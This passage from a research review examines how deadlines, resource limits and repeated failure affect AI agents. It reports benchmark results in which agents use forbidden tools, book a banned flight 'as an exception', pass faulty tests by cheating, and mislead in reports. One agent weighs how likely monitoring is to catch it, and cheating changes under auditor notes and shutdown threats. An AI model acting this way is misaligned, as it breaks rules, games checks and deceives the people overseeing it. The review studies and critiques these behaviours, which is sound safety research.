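Sehgal and colleagues then tried two other additions to the control condition. One repeated the original time limit at every turn, but not the time remaining. The other told the agents to estimate the elapsed time before each reply by dividing the number of words so far by a speaking rate of 2.5 words per second. The table shows the percentage of deals closed.

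| Model | Addition | Control | With the addition | With a countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Repeated limit | 2.3% | 6.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Repeated limit | 40.0% | 47.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Repeated limit | 19.0% | 16.3% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | Estimating time | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | Estimating time | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | Estimating time | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

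Repeating the limit helped only a little, so forgetting the deadline probably wasn't the main problem. GPT-5.1-chat-latest did better when it estimated the time itself than when it was given the countdown. It could already track the time but mostly didn't, or didn't act on it, until prompted to.

The instruction may have failed for GPT-5-mini because the formula ignores the time spent reasoning. In the original control runs, GPT-5.1-chat-latest's negotiations averaged 627 words, or 251 seconds of speech, against an average limit of 300 seconds. GPT-5-mini's averaged 378 words, or 151 seconds, and the model used about 1,500 reasoning tokens per message. The formula would have shown half its time remaining when it had almost none. This can't be the whole explanation, because the instruction also hurt GPT-5-mini when the researchers removed the speaking delay.

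The countdown raised the closing rate in nine of ten model configurations, but the increase was statistically significant in only five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 closed almost no deals in either condition, so its results can't show whether it tracks time. Qwen3-8B with reasoning on used so much time thinking that it sent only about two messages per negotiation. The study didn't compare the models with people, who might also lose track of a deadline mentioned once.

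### When a fallback replaces a late answer

In the negotiations, running out of time meant no deal. Many automated systems instead carry out a preset action, called a fallback, if an answer doesn't arrive in time. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) simulated a laboratory that makes optical fibers and tiny semiconductor particles. A model reads the measurements of a sample and decides whether to accept it. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample.

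Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1, and rejecting earns 0, apart from a tiny penalty for removing the sample. If p is the probability that the sample is good, accepting it earns an average of 2p − 1 points more than the fallback, which is to reject it. The simulation makes it possible to calculate p exactly. Deciding to reject adds nothing, because the system would have rejected the sample anyway.

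One fiber sample had a 99.98% chance of being good. With thinking off, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected it in 0.9 seconds. With thinking on, it correctly accepted the sample but took 3.7 seconds, which missed the 2.1-second deadline, so the system rejected the sample. When the researchers asked again with a 60-second deadline, the model accepted the sample after 5.2 seconds and the system carried out its decision.

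In the main experiment, Haiku judged 1,200 new samples once with thinking and once without. The prompt allowed 60 seconds. The researchers recorded when each answer arrived, then calculated what would have happened under shorter deadlines. The table shows the average gain per decision compared with always rejecting.

| Deadline | Thinking answers on time | Acceptances on time | Gain with thinking | Gain without thinking |
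|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 seconds | 45% | 45 | 0.0230 | 0.0485 |
| 4 seconds | 70% | 75 | 0.0461 | 0.0493 |
| 6 seconds | 90% | 174 | 0.1234 | 0.0501 |
| 10 seconds | 99.7% | 230 | 0.1597 | 0.0501 |
| 60 seconds | 100% | 231 | 0.1605 | 0.0501 |

With enough time, thinking before answering gained more than three times as much over the fallback as answering directly. With a 2.1-second deadline, it gained less than half as much as answering directly, because the most valuable answers arrived too late. Late answers were worth about 0.25 more than the fallback on average, while on-time answers were worth about 0.05 more.

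Although thinking was available, 96% of the on-time answers used no thinking tokens. Answers with more than 400 thinking tokens were worth 0.53 on average, and none arrived within 2.1 seconds. This doesn't prove that thinking made them valuable, because Haiku may have thought longest about samples where a good decision mattered most.

### Why multiplying two averages gives the wrong value

Engineers can estimate what a model delivers by multiplying the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer, but only if late and on-time answers are equally valuable.

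Let t be the share of answers that arrive on time, and suppose that every answer is usable. The average value of all answers is

t × on-time value + (1 − t) × late value

The engineer multiplies this by t. But late answers deliver nothing beyond the fallback, so the value actually delivered is t × on-time value. Subtracting this from the engineer's estimate gives

error = t(1 − t)(late value − on-time value)

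Suppose half the answers arrive on time, and that on-time answers are worth 0.05 and late ones 0.35. The average value is 0.2, so the engineer predicts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The model delivers only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so the prediction is four times the actual value. The error of 0.075 equals the share of answers on time, times the share late, times the difference in value between them (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3).

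For Haiku at 2.1 seconds, the same method predicts 0.0726 per decision, about three times the 0.0230 delivered. Some of this error comes from mixing different kinds of samples. When Barazandeh and colleagues applied the method separately to each group of similar samples and averaged the results, the prediction fell to 0.0470, still about twice the delivered value.

The method also overstated the advantage of thinking over answering directly, by 0.0241 in the main experiment and 0.0191 in a repeat with 300 new samples. But in the repeat, thinking delivered slightly more than answering directly at 2.1 seconds, a difference that could be chance. The overestimate therefore seems more reliable than the ranking of the two modes.

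The researchers detected no such effect for Claude Sonnet 5.5. In their planned tests, thinking didn't clearly improve its decisions, and the deadline didn't clearly change the value of thinking. Sonnet already decided well without thinking, so there was less to lose. A later, exploratory calculation found no clear overestimate at 2.1 seconds but a small one at 4 seconds.

To avoid the error, an evaluator can record each answer's value and arrival time together and count late answers as the fallback before averaging. This can change which model looks best. On a separate set of decisions, chosen to include many difficult ones, Claude Opus 5.5's answers were worth 0.454 with no deadline, while Sonnet's answers without thinking were worth 0.307. By 2.1 seconds, Opus had delivered a value of 0.047 and Sonnet 0.284.

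### A different decision from the same judgment

Haiku with thinking accepted 231 of the 1,200 samples (19%). Under the 2.1-second deadline, the system would have accepted 45 (4%). Haiku's answers were the same in both cases, and the additional rejections came from the fallback. Someone who saw only the laboratory's records might wrongly conclude that time pressure had made Haiku more cautious.

The probability that a system carries out the fallback action is

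P(fallback action) = P(model chooses it) + P(model chooses something else and is late)

The second term can't be negative, so discarding late answers can only move decisions towards the fallback. With Haiku, this raised the share of rejected samples from 81% to 96%. If the fallback had been to accept the sample, the system would have accepted 702 samples (59%) with the same answers and arrival times, and Haiku would have seemed too ready to accept samples.

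Changing the fallback can also make the engineer's estimate err in the opposite direction. When Barazandeh and colleagues rescored the answers with acceptance as the fallback, multiplying the averages understated thinking's advantage at 4 and 6 seconds.

In the contract example, suppose the company's software shreds the papers at noon unless it receives an instruction to keep them. If the model replies "yes, one copy" at 12:01, it has read clause 9 correctly, but its answer comes too late to save the papers.

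A model that knows about a short deadline might also decide differently. To check this, the researchers stated the real deadline in the prompt for 240 decisions from the more difficult set. The value delivered changed by no more than about 0.02, though the margin of error allows for changes of up to 0.05. Opus chose the same action as before in 97% of cases, but Haiku with a 2.1-second deadline did so in only 85%. Some of Haiku's changes were probably chance, since Haiku without thinking changed 23 of 240 answers when the researchers simply asked again. They didn't repeat the requests with thinking this way, so we can't tell how much the stated deadline affected Haiku's judgment.

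Other people's requests can also make a system more likely to use its fallback. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on a single graphics card with a 45-second deadline. The share of answers in thinking mode that were usable and on time fell from 79.2% when 8 requests arrived together to 1.4% when 56 did. With 56 requests, the card produced about three times as many tokens per second in total, but each answer took more than twice as long. The model couldn't have allowed for this slowdown by counting its own tokens.

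### When the situation changes while the model thinks

The laboratory samples stayed the same while Haiku was thinking, but in many real tasks the situation changes, and an answer that was right when the model started reasoning can be wrong by the time it arrives. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 50 games and web tasks, such as bidding in a live auction, both with the clock paused while the model reasoned and with the clock running. If the model gave no valid action, the software made it wait, which is another fallback.

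Claude Opus 5 completed 70% of the tasks with the clock paused and 14% with it running. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 70% to 24%. In another test, the clock advanced one second for every 64 tokens, to separate the amount of reasoning from the speed of the server. Opus then completed 30% and Gemini 34%, so slow servers explain only part of the drop. More reasoning effort helped every model compared when the clock was paused, but had mixed effects when it was running.

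The evidence changes during the delay, so these drops don't measure worse judgment about the same evidence. They do show how misleading a test with a paused clock can be. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that control robots, makes the same criticism of simulators that pause while the model computes. It adds that developers rarely specify whether the robot should meanwhile hold still, continue its last command or retreat to safety.

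One remedy is to run a fast and a slow process together, so that an answer better than the fallback is ready if the slow one is late. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (2025), an agent that did this in three games outperformed agents using only one process as the tasks became harder and the time pressure increased. Barazandeh and colleagues tried a similar rule for the laboratory. They requested answers with and without thinking, and used the thinking answer if it arrived in time. On recorded answers, this gained 0.0077 per decision over the better single mode and cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone. In a live test with 600 new samples, the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

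## Agents that break rules when time or resources run short

When Haiku's answer arrived late, the laboratory's software rejected the sample and the model could do nothing about it. An agent can often break a rule to save time, for example by filing the contract review without the lawyer's sign-off. Ozer and Nti cite an early study, from 2023, in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn found that language models in a simulated trading job deceived their users under pressure.

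Later studies report that many agents break rules under pressure, but a deadline is rarely the only pressure. The permitted route may also be blocked, and the agent may have already failed several times. To measure the effect of time pressure, we have to separate it from these other causes.

### A permitted tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these experiments. It pairs each of 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks. The scenarios simulate jobs in computer security, biology, chemistry and running AI systems. The tools are also simulated, so a dangerous choice has no real consequences.

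Each task works like this:

1. The researchers give the agent a job and two tools that could finish it. They forbid one of the tools and describe the serious harm it would cause.
2. The agent collects the information it needs and tries the permitted tool, which always returns an error. The researchers make clear that the fault lies in the system and not in the agent's request.
3. After 12 turns, or sooner if the agent gives up, it receives a message that puts it under pressure to finish. There are 12 of these messages, each more forceful than the last, and the agent gets up to 12 more turns after each.
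4. The run ends when the agent uses the forbidden tool or gets through all the messages without using it.

In the time condition, the deadline moves from more than six months away to less than an hour away. In the resource condition, the agent reads that computing power is shrinking, tools are getting more expensive and data is becoming unreliable. These are perceived limits, since no clock is running and the agent gets 12 turns per message regardless.

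The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each agent used the forbidden tool. The last column gives the percentage when the researchers replaced the tool's alarming name with a harmless-sounding one.

| Model | Before any pressure | Time | Resources | All six kinds | All six, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2 | 12.6 | 11.9 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| o4-mini | 7.8 | 16.9 | 18.7 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
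| o3-mini | 15.6 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 33.2 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 44.4 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 81.8 | 81.2 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5 | 67.1 | 65.4 | 68.0 | 74.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 80.2 | 70.3 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 15.9 | 17.3 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9 | 53.1 | 60.0 | 55.4 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6 | 67.3 | 66.5 | 66.5 | 83.7 |
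| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9 | 20.1 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 75.2 | 80.0 |
| Average | 18.6 | 46.4 | 48.2 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Every model used the forbidden tool more often by the end of the pressure messages than before they began. When the researchers asked whether they were allowed to use the tool, the agents answered "no" over 99% of the time, so they could identify it as forbidden. Qwen 3 8B's overall score of 75.2% is higher than its score for any single kind of pressure, so at least one of its figures must be wrong. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may behave differently.

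Time pressure was about as effective as the other five kinds of pressure. The averages for the six kinds ranged from 42.8%, when the messages offered the agent more influence, to 49.0%, when they warned of financial losses.

The tool's name mattered more than the pressure for some models. Claude Sonnet 4's use of the forbidden tool rose from 3.6% to 12.2% of tasks over the 12 pressure messages, but it reached 47.1% when the tool had a harmless-sounding name. Judging by the published breakdown, the model used the harmless-sounding tool in about 21% of tasks before any pressure message. The researchers kept the tool's function and the warning about its consequences the same, but their appendix lists a separate description for each version, so the name may not explain the whole increase. The name made little difference to Gemini 2.0 Flash, perhaps because it was already using the forbidden tool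 in most tasks.

### What the messages change besides the deadline

Sehwag and colleagues conclude that pressure erodes safety. But their time messages change much more than the deadline. The predicted loss from a delay grows from under 5% of operations to over 95%, and the agent's managers go from checking its progress once a month to once a second. The messages also begin as automated notices and end up coming from board members.

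The other five kinds of pressure also include an approaching deadline, so we can't isolate the effect of a deadline by comparing the time messages with the others. In one published run, a manager gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 96 hours to finish a security audit and mentioned that monitoring had about a 9% chance of catching unauthorized actions. The agent cited both facts in its reasoning and then used the forbidden tool.

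The comparison with the baseline has another problem. An agent gets up to 12 turns before the first pressure message, but up to 156 in the whole run. Even if the messages had no effect, it would have many more chances to use the forbidden tool. GPT-4o did so in 4.7% of tasks before any pressure. If it had the same chance at each of the 13 stages, its total would be

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ = 46.5%

GPT-4o's actual score was 46.1%. The formula's prediction was close partly by luck, because the model's chance of using the tool wasn't constant. Some tasks are also more tempting than others, so an agent that resists using the tool once in a task will probably resist again. Extra turns therefore have a smaller effect than the formula suggests. Ten of the other models scored below their predicted figures. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which reached 77.8% against a predicted 39%, so something in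 the messages clearly affected it.

The timing of the violations doesn't suggest that deadlines caused them either. Averaged across models, 35% came before any pressure message and another 23% came after the first, when the deadline was still more than six months away. Under 4% came after either of the last two messages, when less than an hour was left.

That last figure could mislead, because an agent that has already used the forbidden tool can't do so again. For GPT-4o, we can allow for this by looking only at the tasks where it hadn't yet used the tool. Its chance of using the tool was about 4% before any message, 11% after the first and 2% after the second. From the fourth message onward, the chance stayed between 3% and 6%, with no upward trend, while the time left fell to under an hour. The tasks left by then were the ones where GPT-4o had gone longest without using the tool, which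 could hide some effect of the deadline. But the jump after the first message looks more like a reaction to being asked again after a failure than to the deadline.

The design also leaves the agent no good way to stop, because if it reports that it can't finish safely, it gets the next message. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of the stages, more than any other model, and each time the researchers sent it a stronger demand. In the earlier inequality, this sets the value of an honest "not finished" close to zero. That is realistic for some workplaces, but it means the score reflects persistent demands as well as time pressure.

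A fairer baseline would give the agent 12 neutral messages from the same senders and the same number of turns. Another group could have a permitted tool that starts working after a few attempts. Sehwag and colleagues don't report either comparison.

Other work also shows that an agent's behavior can depend on details unrelated to pressure. The UK AI Security Institute compared strategic features of a test scenario, such as a threat to the model's continued operation, with other features, such as the scenario's date or an instruction to avoid misaligned behavior. The strategic features explained only about half of the changes in behavior.

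### Ordinary goals that conflict with rules

Travel plans and web tasks can produce similar conflicts without a dangerous tool. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, use the term "agentic pressure" for the tension that arises when an agent can no longer reach its goal within the rules. They mean a feature of the agent's situation, not a feeling, and they distinguish three sources:

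- **Resource scarcity** includes deadlines, step limits and budgets that leave too little for the required checks.
- **Environmental friction** covers broken tools, missing information and rules that don't fit the situation.
- **Social inducement** comes from the user, who may stress the urgency, plead, or make an unauthorized shortcut available.

They first tried to produce this pressure without urging the agent to do anything. On a travel-planning benchmark, they extended the tasks to more than 50 steps and made some tools unreliable. The agents then met fewer requirements, especially explicit ones such as a budget. These failures may come from the effects of long inputs described earlier, since an agent can lose track of a budget over 50 steps without choosing to break it.

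Jiang and Tang's main experiment gave agents goals that conflicted with their rules. In one example, the user urgently needed to reach Tokyo by 9:00, but the agent was not allowed to book a flight. It searched for trains and found that the fastest would arrive five hours late. After several more attempts, it decided to book a flight "as an exception". Jiang and Tang report that without the urgent wording, the agent refused and explained that no permitted route was available.

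This is one of the few comparisons here that removes the urgency while leaving the task impossible. It suggests that urgency can matter, but it is a single case. Jiang and Tang don't report a rate for that comparison, so we don't know how often the agent would have booked the flight without the urgent wording.

The results reported for the full set of tasks are the average share of applicable rules that the agent followed at each step and the share of tasks in which it succeeded. Success includes both reaching the goal by breaking a rule and refusing an impossible task with a good explanation. GPT-4o also scored, from 0 to 5, how strongly each agent's written reasoning justified overriding a rule.

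| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Tasks succeeded, low pressure | Tasks succeeded, high pressure | Justification score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% | 3.2 |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% | 4.6 |

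All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that capable agents give up safety to achieve more. GPT-4o fits this description, since its success rate rose by 8.1 percentage points. Llama's rose by 1.9 points, but the other three models succeeded less often. Gemini had the largest drops in both rule-following and success.

### Whether better reasoning makes agents less safe

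GPT-4o rated the more capable models' justifications for breaking rules as more persuasive. Jiang and Tang also argue that advanced reasoning speeds up the decline in safety, but their results don't support this well.

Rule-following fell by the most percentage points in GPT-4o and Gemini, but they also started from much higher levels. In relative terms, it fell by 23% in GPT-4o and 24% in Qwen3-8B, the smallest model. Even under high pressure, GPT-4o followed more rules than Llama or either Qwen model did under low pressure. Llama's rule-following fell the least, although its justification score was in the middle. A judge can give a weaker model a low score because the model fails without explaining itself.

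GPT-4o also gave itself the highest score. Jiang and Tang compared its judgments with human judgments on a small sample, and they acknowledge that it may favor reasoning like its own.

A better test is to have the same model reason more. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to criticize their plans before acting, both gave stronger justifications, but their rule-following under high pressure changed only slightly and in opposite directions. GPT-4o's justification score rose from 4.6 to 4.8, while its rule-following fell from 54.5% to 52.9%. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 3.2 to 3.8, and its rule-following rose from 32.8% to 33.4%. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

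Repeating the rules prominently in the instructions had mixed results too. It raised Qwen3-32B's rule-following under high pressure from 32.8% to 40.9% but lowered GPT-4o's from 54.5% to 51.1%.

### Hiding the pressure from the planner

Jiang and Tang propose a remedy called pressure isolation. One part of the system decides what to do without receiving urgent messages or information about the failures that pile up along the way, and another part deals with the outside world. In the contract example, the part that decides whether the review needs a lawyer's sign-off wouldn't receive the client's request to have it by noon.

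| Model | Rules followed under high pressure, normal agent | With isolation | Fall from low to high pressure, normal agent | With isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 32.8% | 35.4% | 13.0 points | 4.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.8% | 55.8% | 22.4 points | 12.5 points |
| GPT-4o | 54.5% | 56.1% | 16.6 points | 14.6 points |

Isolation helped Gemini most, adding 9 points to its rule-following under high pressure and 3.5 to its success rate. GPT-4o gained only 1.6 points of rule-following, and its success rate fell from 69.0% to 63.2%. For Qwen3-32B, the drop in rule-following between low and high pressure shrank by 8.3 points, but 5.7 of those came from worse rule-following under low pressure, so the smaller drop overstates the benefit.

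Jiang and Tang say the improvement confirms that perceived pressure causes the violations. But isolation also hides the failed searches and broken tools, which are evidence about what is possible. For example, an agent that doesn't know the trains are late has no reason to consider a flight. To test urgency alone, the researchers would have to hide the urgent wording and leave the search results visible.

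Hiding a real deadline can also lead to bad decisions. An agent that has until noon should perhaps phone the lawyer first, but it can't plan for that if it doesn't know the deadline. A developer could instead give the deadline to the part of the agent that schedules tasks and keep it from the part that approves rule exceptions. Jiang and Tang also tried checking each plan against the rules before carrying it out, which improved results by only 3.2% in preliminary tests.

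### A formula for the pressure

In September 2026, Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, proposed a formula for how the pressure builds:

P = σ(W/R × M)

W is the work still needed, R is the agent's remaining time or other resources, and M is a multiplier for the user's urgency, set to 1 for a neutral user. The function σ represents how sensitive a particular model is.

Suppose an agent needs 10 more steps and has 20 left, so W/R is 0.5. After some failed tool calls, it needs 15 steps with 10 left, so W/R rises to 1.5. An urgent user with M = 2 would double that to 3. The formula predicts that urgency has little effect when there is plenty of time and a large effect when time is short.

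The agent then chooses the action with the lowest loss, which is P times the chance that the action fails, plus a penalty λ if it breaks a rule. If following the rules fails with probability f₁ and breaking them fails with probability f₂, breaking them is the better choice when

P(f₁ − f₂) > λ

The paper gives the threshold as P > λ, which is right only if following the rules is certain to fail and breaking them is certain to work. It also calls the decline in safety inevitable as resources run out. But its own formula, like the earlier inequality, implies that an agent gains nothing from breaking a rule that isn't in the way, because f₁ and f₂ are then equal.

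The formula has no term for the value of an honest report that the job can't be done, so it treats such a report as an ordinary failure. The paper presents the formula as a conceptual model, not a way to calculate real values. Its results table repeats the figures from March, so the prediction about urgency and scarcity still needs a test that varies the two separately.

### Coding tasks that no honest solution can pass

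Ozer and Nti, whose delay-discounting experiment was described earlier, also tested whether agents cheat on impossible coding tasks. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to pick the best-looking result afterward.

The researchers wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, a program that converts Celsius to Fahrenheit should turn 100 degrees into 212, but the faulty test required 210. The researchers asked the agent to follow the specification, told it not to change the test file, and said they would accept the work when all the tests passed.

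An agent cheated if it edited the tests anyway or wrote a program that gave the wrong answer the faulty test required. Both are reward hacking, which means meeting the measured goal without doing what the researchers intended. An honest agent would leave one test failing and report the contradiction.

Five models did every task under three levels of pressure, with and without a note that a human auditor would review all file changes, for a total of 600 runs. The researchers later added Gemini and Kimi as an exploratory extension.

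| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 120 | Runs in which it edited the tests | Cheating runs with a clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 9 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 18 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 120 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 83 (69%) | 0 | 70 |

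The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. GPT-5.6 usually changed its program to satisfy the test and reported that all five tests passed. In one report, it called the wrong temperature a "calibration expectation", which a reader could easily mistake for part of the specification. Kimi also cheated often, but it usually explained what it had done and asked the team to correct the test.

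In 97% of the 467 cheating runs, two AI judges agreed that the agent's reasoning recognized the conflict. Before the coding tasks, Ozer and Nti gave 200 hypothetical workplace dilemmas to GPT-5.6, which rejected the shortcut in all of them. Its stated choices therefore did not predict what it did in the coding tasks.

"Cheating" is a slightly harsh word for some of these runs. The instructions required the agent's work to pass every test, and didn't say what to do if that conflicted with the specification. Only 27 of the 264 cheating runs in the main experiment broke the explicit rule against editing the tests. In the rest, the agent had to disobey either the specification or the instruction to pass every test. It could still have told the user about the conflict, so the unclear reports are harder to excuse.

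### Repeated failure and the threat of shutdown

The pressure in these tasks was either a history of repeated failure or a threat to shut the agent down. When the researchers combined the two, pressure raised the odds of cheating by 76%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 207%. The p-value was 0.046, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

But the study had four registered hypotheses, and the more hypotheses a study tests, the more likely one is to succeed by chance. The Holm correction, which allows for this, raised the p-value to 0.093, so the registered test didn't establish that pressure causes cheating. The auditor's note seemed to reduce cheating, but that result wasn't significant after the correction either.

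An exploratory analysis then looked at the two kinds of pressure separately. Among the three models that cheated in the main experiment, the cheating rate was 68% with no pressure, 86% after repeated failure and 67% under the shutdown threat. The odds of cheating were more than four times as high after repeated failure as with no pressure, a difference that chance does not easily explain. Combining the two kinds of pressure had hidden this increase. But the researchers separated them only after seeing the registered results, so a new experiment should test the finding. They suggest that models may treat an explicit shutdown threat as a sign of a test, while criticism for failure looks like ordinary work.

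The averages also hid large differences in how models responded to the auditor's note. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of runs without the note and 75% with it, while Kimi's rate fell from 95% (57 of 60 runs) to 43% (26 of 60). DeepSeek and Qwen cheated at about the same rate with or without the note, although with it they more often considered in their reasoning whether someone would notice.

### Clarifying the instructions

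The most effective change addressed conflicts between the tests and the specification, not pressure. Ozer and Nti told the agent that if a test contradicted the specification, it should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain why. They added that reporting such a conflict was "an acceptable outcome". They still told the agent that they would accept the work when all tests passed.

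None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs with this instruction. In the matching runs without it, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time. In 279 of the 280 runs, the agent left the faulty test failing and reported the conflict. A history of repeated failure made no difference.

This shows that the agents could act honestly despite the pressure. But we can't tell which part of the instruction worked. Although Ozer and Nti describe it as one sentence, it is two, and it contains at least three parts: a rule about which instruction comes first, a ban on the particular shortcut, and an assurance that an honest report is good enough. The assurance raises r, the value of reporting that the work isn't finished.

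*PropensityBench* suggests that a prohibition alone may not be enough. Its agents were clearly warned against using the forbidden tool, but many used it anyway. They were not told that stopping was acceptable, and whenever they gave up, they got another demand. The comparison is loose because the models were older and the tasks very different. A researcher could test the idea by telling agents in half of the *PropensityBench* runs that stopping is acceptable, and changing nothing else.

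Developers should clarify the instructions wherever they can foresee a conflict, since this takes little effort. For the contract agent, they might write that no review may go out without a signature and that "waiting for the lawyer" is an acceptable status at noon. But developers can't foresee every conflict, and the Claude models didn't need clearer instructions in these coding tasks, so it is worth separately measuring how agents behave without such guidance.

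### How much of the rule-breaking is due to time

Ozer and Nti used time pressure only in the hypothetical dilemmas, as one of five levels, and they tested the overall trend across the levels, not the effect of time pressure alone. The coding tasks had no deadline, yet three models cheated in 68% of the coding runs that had no added pressure. An unreachable goal and unclear priorities were enough to produce this kind of behavior without a deadline.

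In *PropensityBench*, the time messages led to violations in 46.4% of tasks, almost the same as the average of 46.7% for the other five kinds of pressure. Since all six included a deadline, this shows only that adding higher stakes and more urgent language to a deadline was no more effective than adding another pressure, such as a threat of financial loss, and not that deadlines are harmless. The Tokyo example is better evidence for an effect of urgency, but it comes without a rate.

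We can't tell from these results what share of rule-breaking is due to time pressure itself. The best-supported part of the explanation is that agents break rules when the permitted method fails and they are still expected to finish the task. A deadline can create that situation by making the permitted method too slow.

A researcher could separate the effects by running the contract task in four versions. The lawyer is either at her desk or away until two, and the review is due either at noon or at five. The agent can get her sign-off and finish on time except when she is away and the review is due at noon. If agents skip the sign-off only in that version, the deadline matters because it leaves no time to get the sign-off. If they also skip it more often with the noon deadline than with the five o'clock deadline when the lawyer is at her desk, the shortage of time has an effect of its own.

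## What changes inside a model under pressure

In Ozer and Nti's coding tasks, agents seemed to cheat more after repeated failure, but the experiment recorded only what they wrote and did. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and other interpretability researchers at Anthropic measured what happens inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it works. They found an internal pattern linked to the word "desperate" and showed that strengthening it makes the model cheat more often.

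### How Anthropic derived the patterns

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. A concept can correspond to a pattern in these numbers, and researchers can then measure how strongly the pattern is present. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for the patterns of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate":

1. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who feels that emotion.
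2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activations over each story, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
3. They averaged the results for each word and subtracted the average for all 171 words.
4. They removed the main patterns that also appear in unemotional conversations.

These patterns seem to track meaning, not just emotional vocabulary. To test this, the researchers wrote prompts in which only a number changes. In one, a user reports taking Tylenol for back pain. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the "afraid" pattern got stronger and the "calm" pattern got weaker. In another, the user feels great, says the pain is gone and asks for more. The "terrified" pattern was still stronger when the dose was 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. The difference appeared mainly in the later layers, once the model had combined the number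 with its context.

The model's internal representations of emotion mostly reflect whichever emotion is relevant to the text it is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they temporarily follow the character's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity that represents Claude's own emotional state, though the model can access earlier activations through attention.

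### Shrinking budgets and failed attempts

Anthropic's 2026 summary of the paper *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes a long coding session in which the "desperate" pattern became active when Claude detected how quickly it was using up its token budget. According to Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about 'emotions'?*, the model's reasoning then included, "I need to be efficient. Let me continue with the remaining tasks."

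Resolving to be efficient is a sensible response to a shrinking budget. Rust writes that the pattern prompted this resolve, but the order of events in one session can't establish that, since noticing the budget could have caused both. We also can't tell from this example whether the pattern is related to the early stopping that Cognition saw in the same model. To find out, researchers could run the same session with and without a falling token count, and compare the pattern and when the model stops.

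In the other example, Claude has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than any program that works for all lists can. Its first program is correct but too slow, and further attempts fail. It then notices that all the test lists share a mathematical property, which allows a fast shortcut that wouldn't work for lists in general. The "desperate" pattern was weak during the first attempt, rose after each failure and spiked when Claude considered the shortcut. It fell once the shortcut had passed the tests.

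The time limit in this example applies to the program, and Claude could keep trying. The example therefore shows what happens when a goal is out of reach, and doesn't isolate the effect of a deadline on the model's own work.

A similar sequence appears in a second model from Anthropic. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) describes a case from the Claude Mythos Preview system card in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. "Desperate" rose during the real attempts and fell when the model settled on a trick that made the problem trivial. It rose again briefly when the model doubted the trick, then "hopeful" and "satisfied" replaced it as the model presented its incorrect proof.

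### Adding and subtracting the pattern

These readings show that the pattern and the cheating occur together. To test for a causal effect, the researchers used steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activations, or subtracting it, while the model runs. The prompt stays the same. In symbols,

h′ = h + s × n × v

where h is the model's activations at one token, v is the pattern scaled to a length of 1, and n is the average length of the activations over a large set of texts. The dose s is positive when the researchers add the pattern and negative when they subtract it. With a dose of 0.5, the added pattern is half as long as a typical set of activations.

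Sofroniew and colleagues used that dose to test which tasks the model prefers. They gave each task an Elo score, a rating based on how often the model chose it over the others. Adding "blissful" while the model read about a task raised the task's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model would otherwise choose a task half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added.

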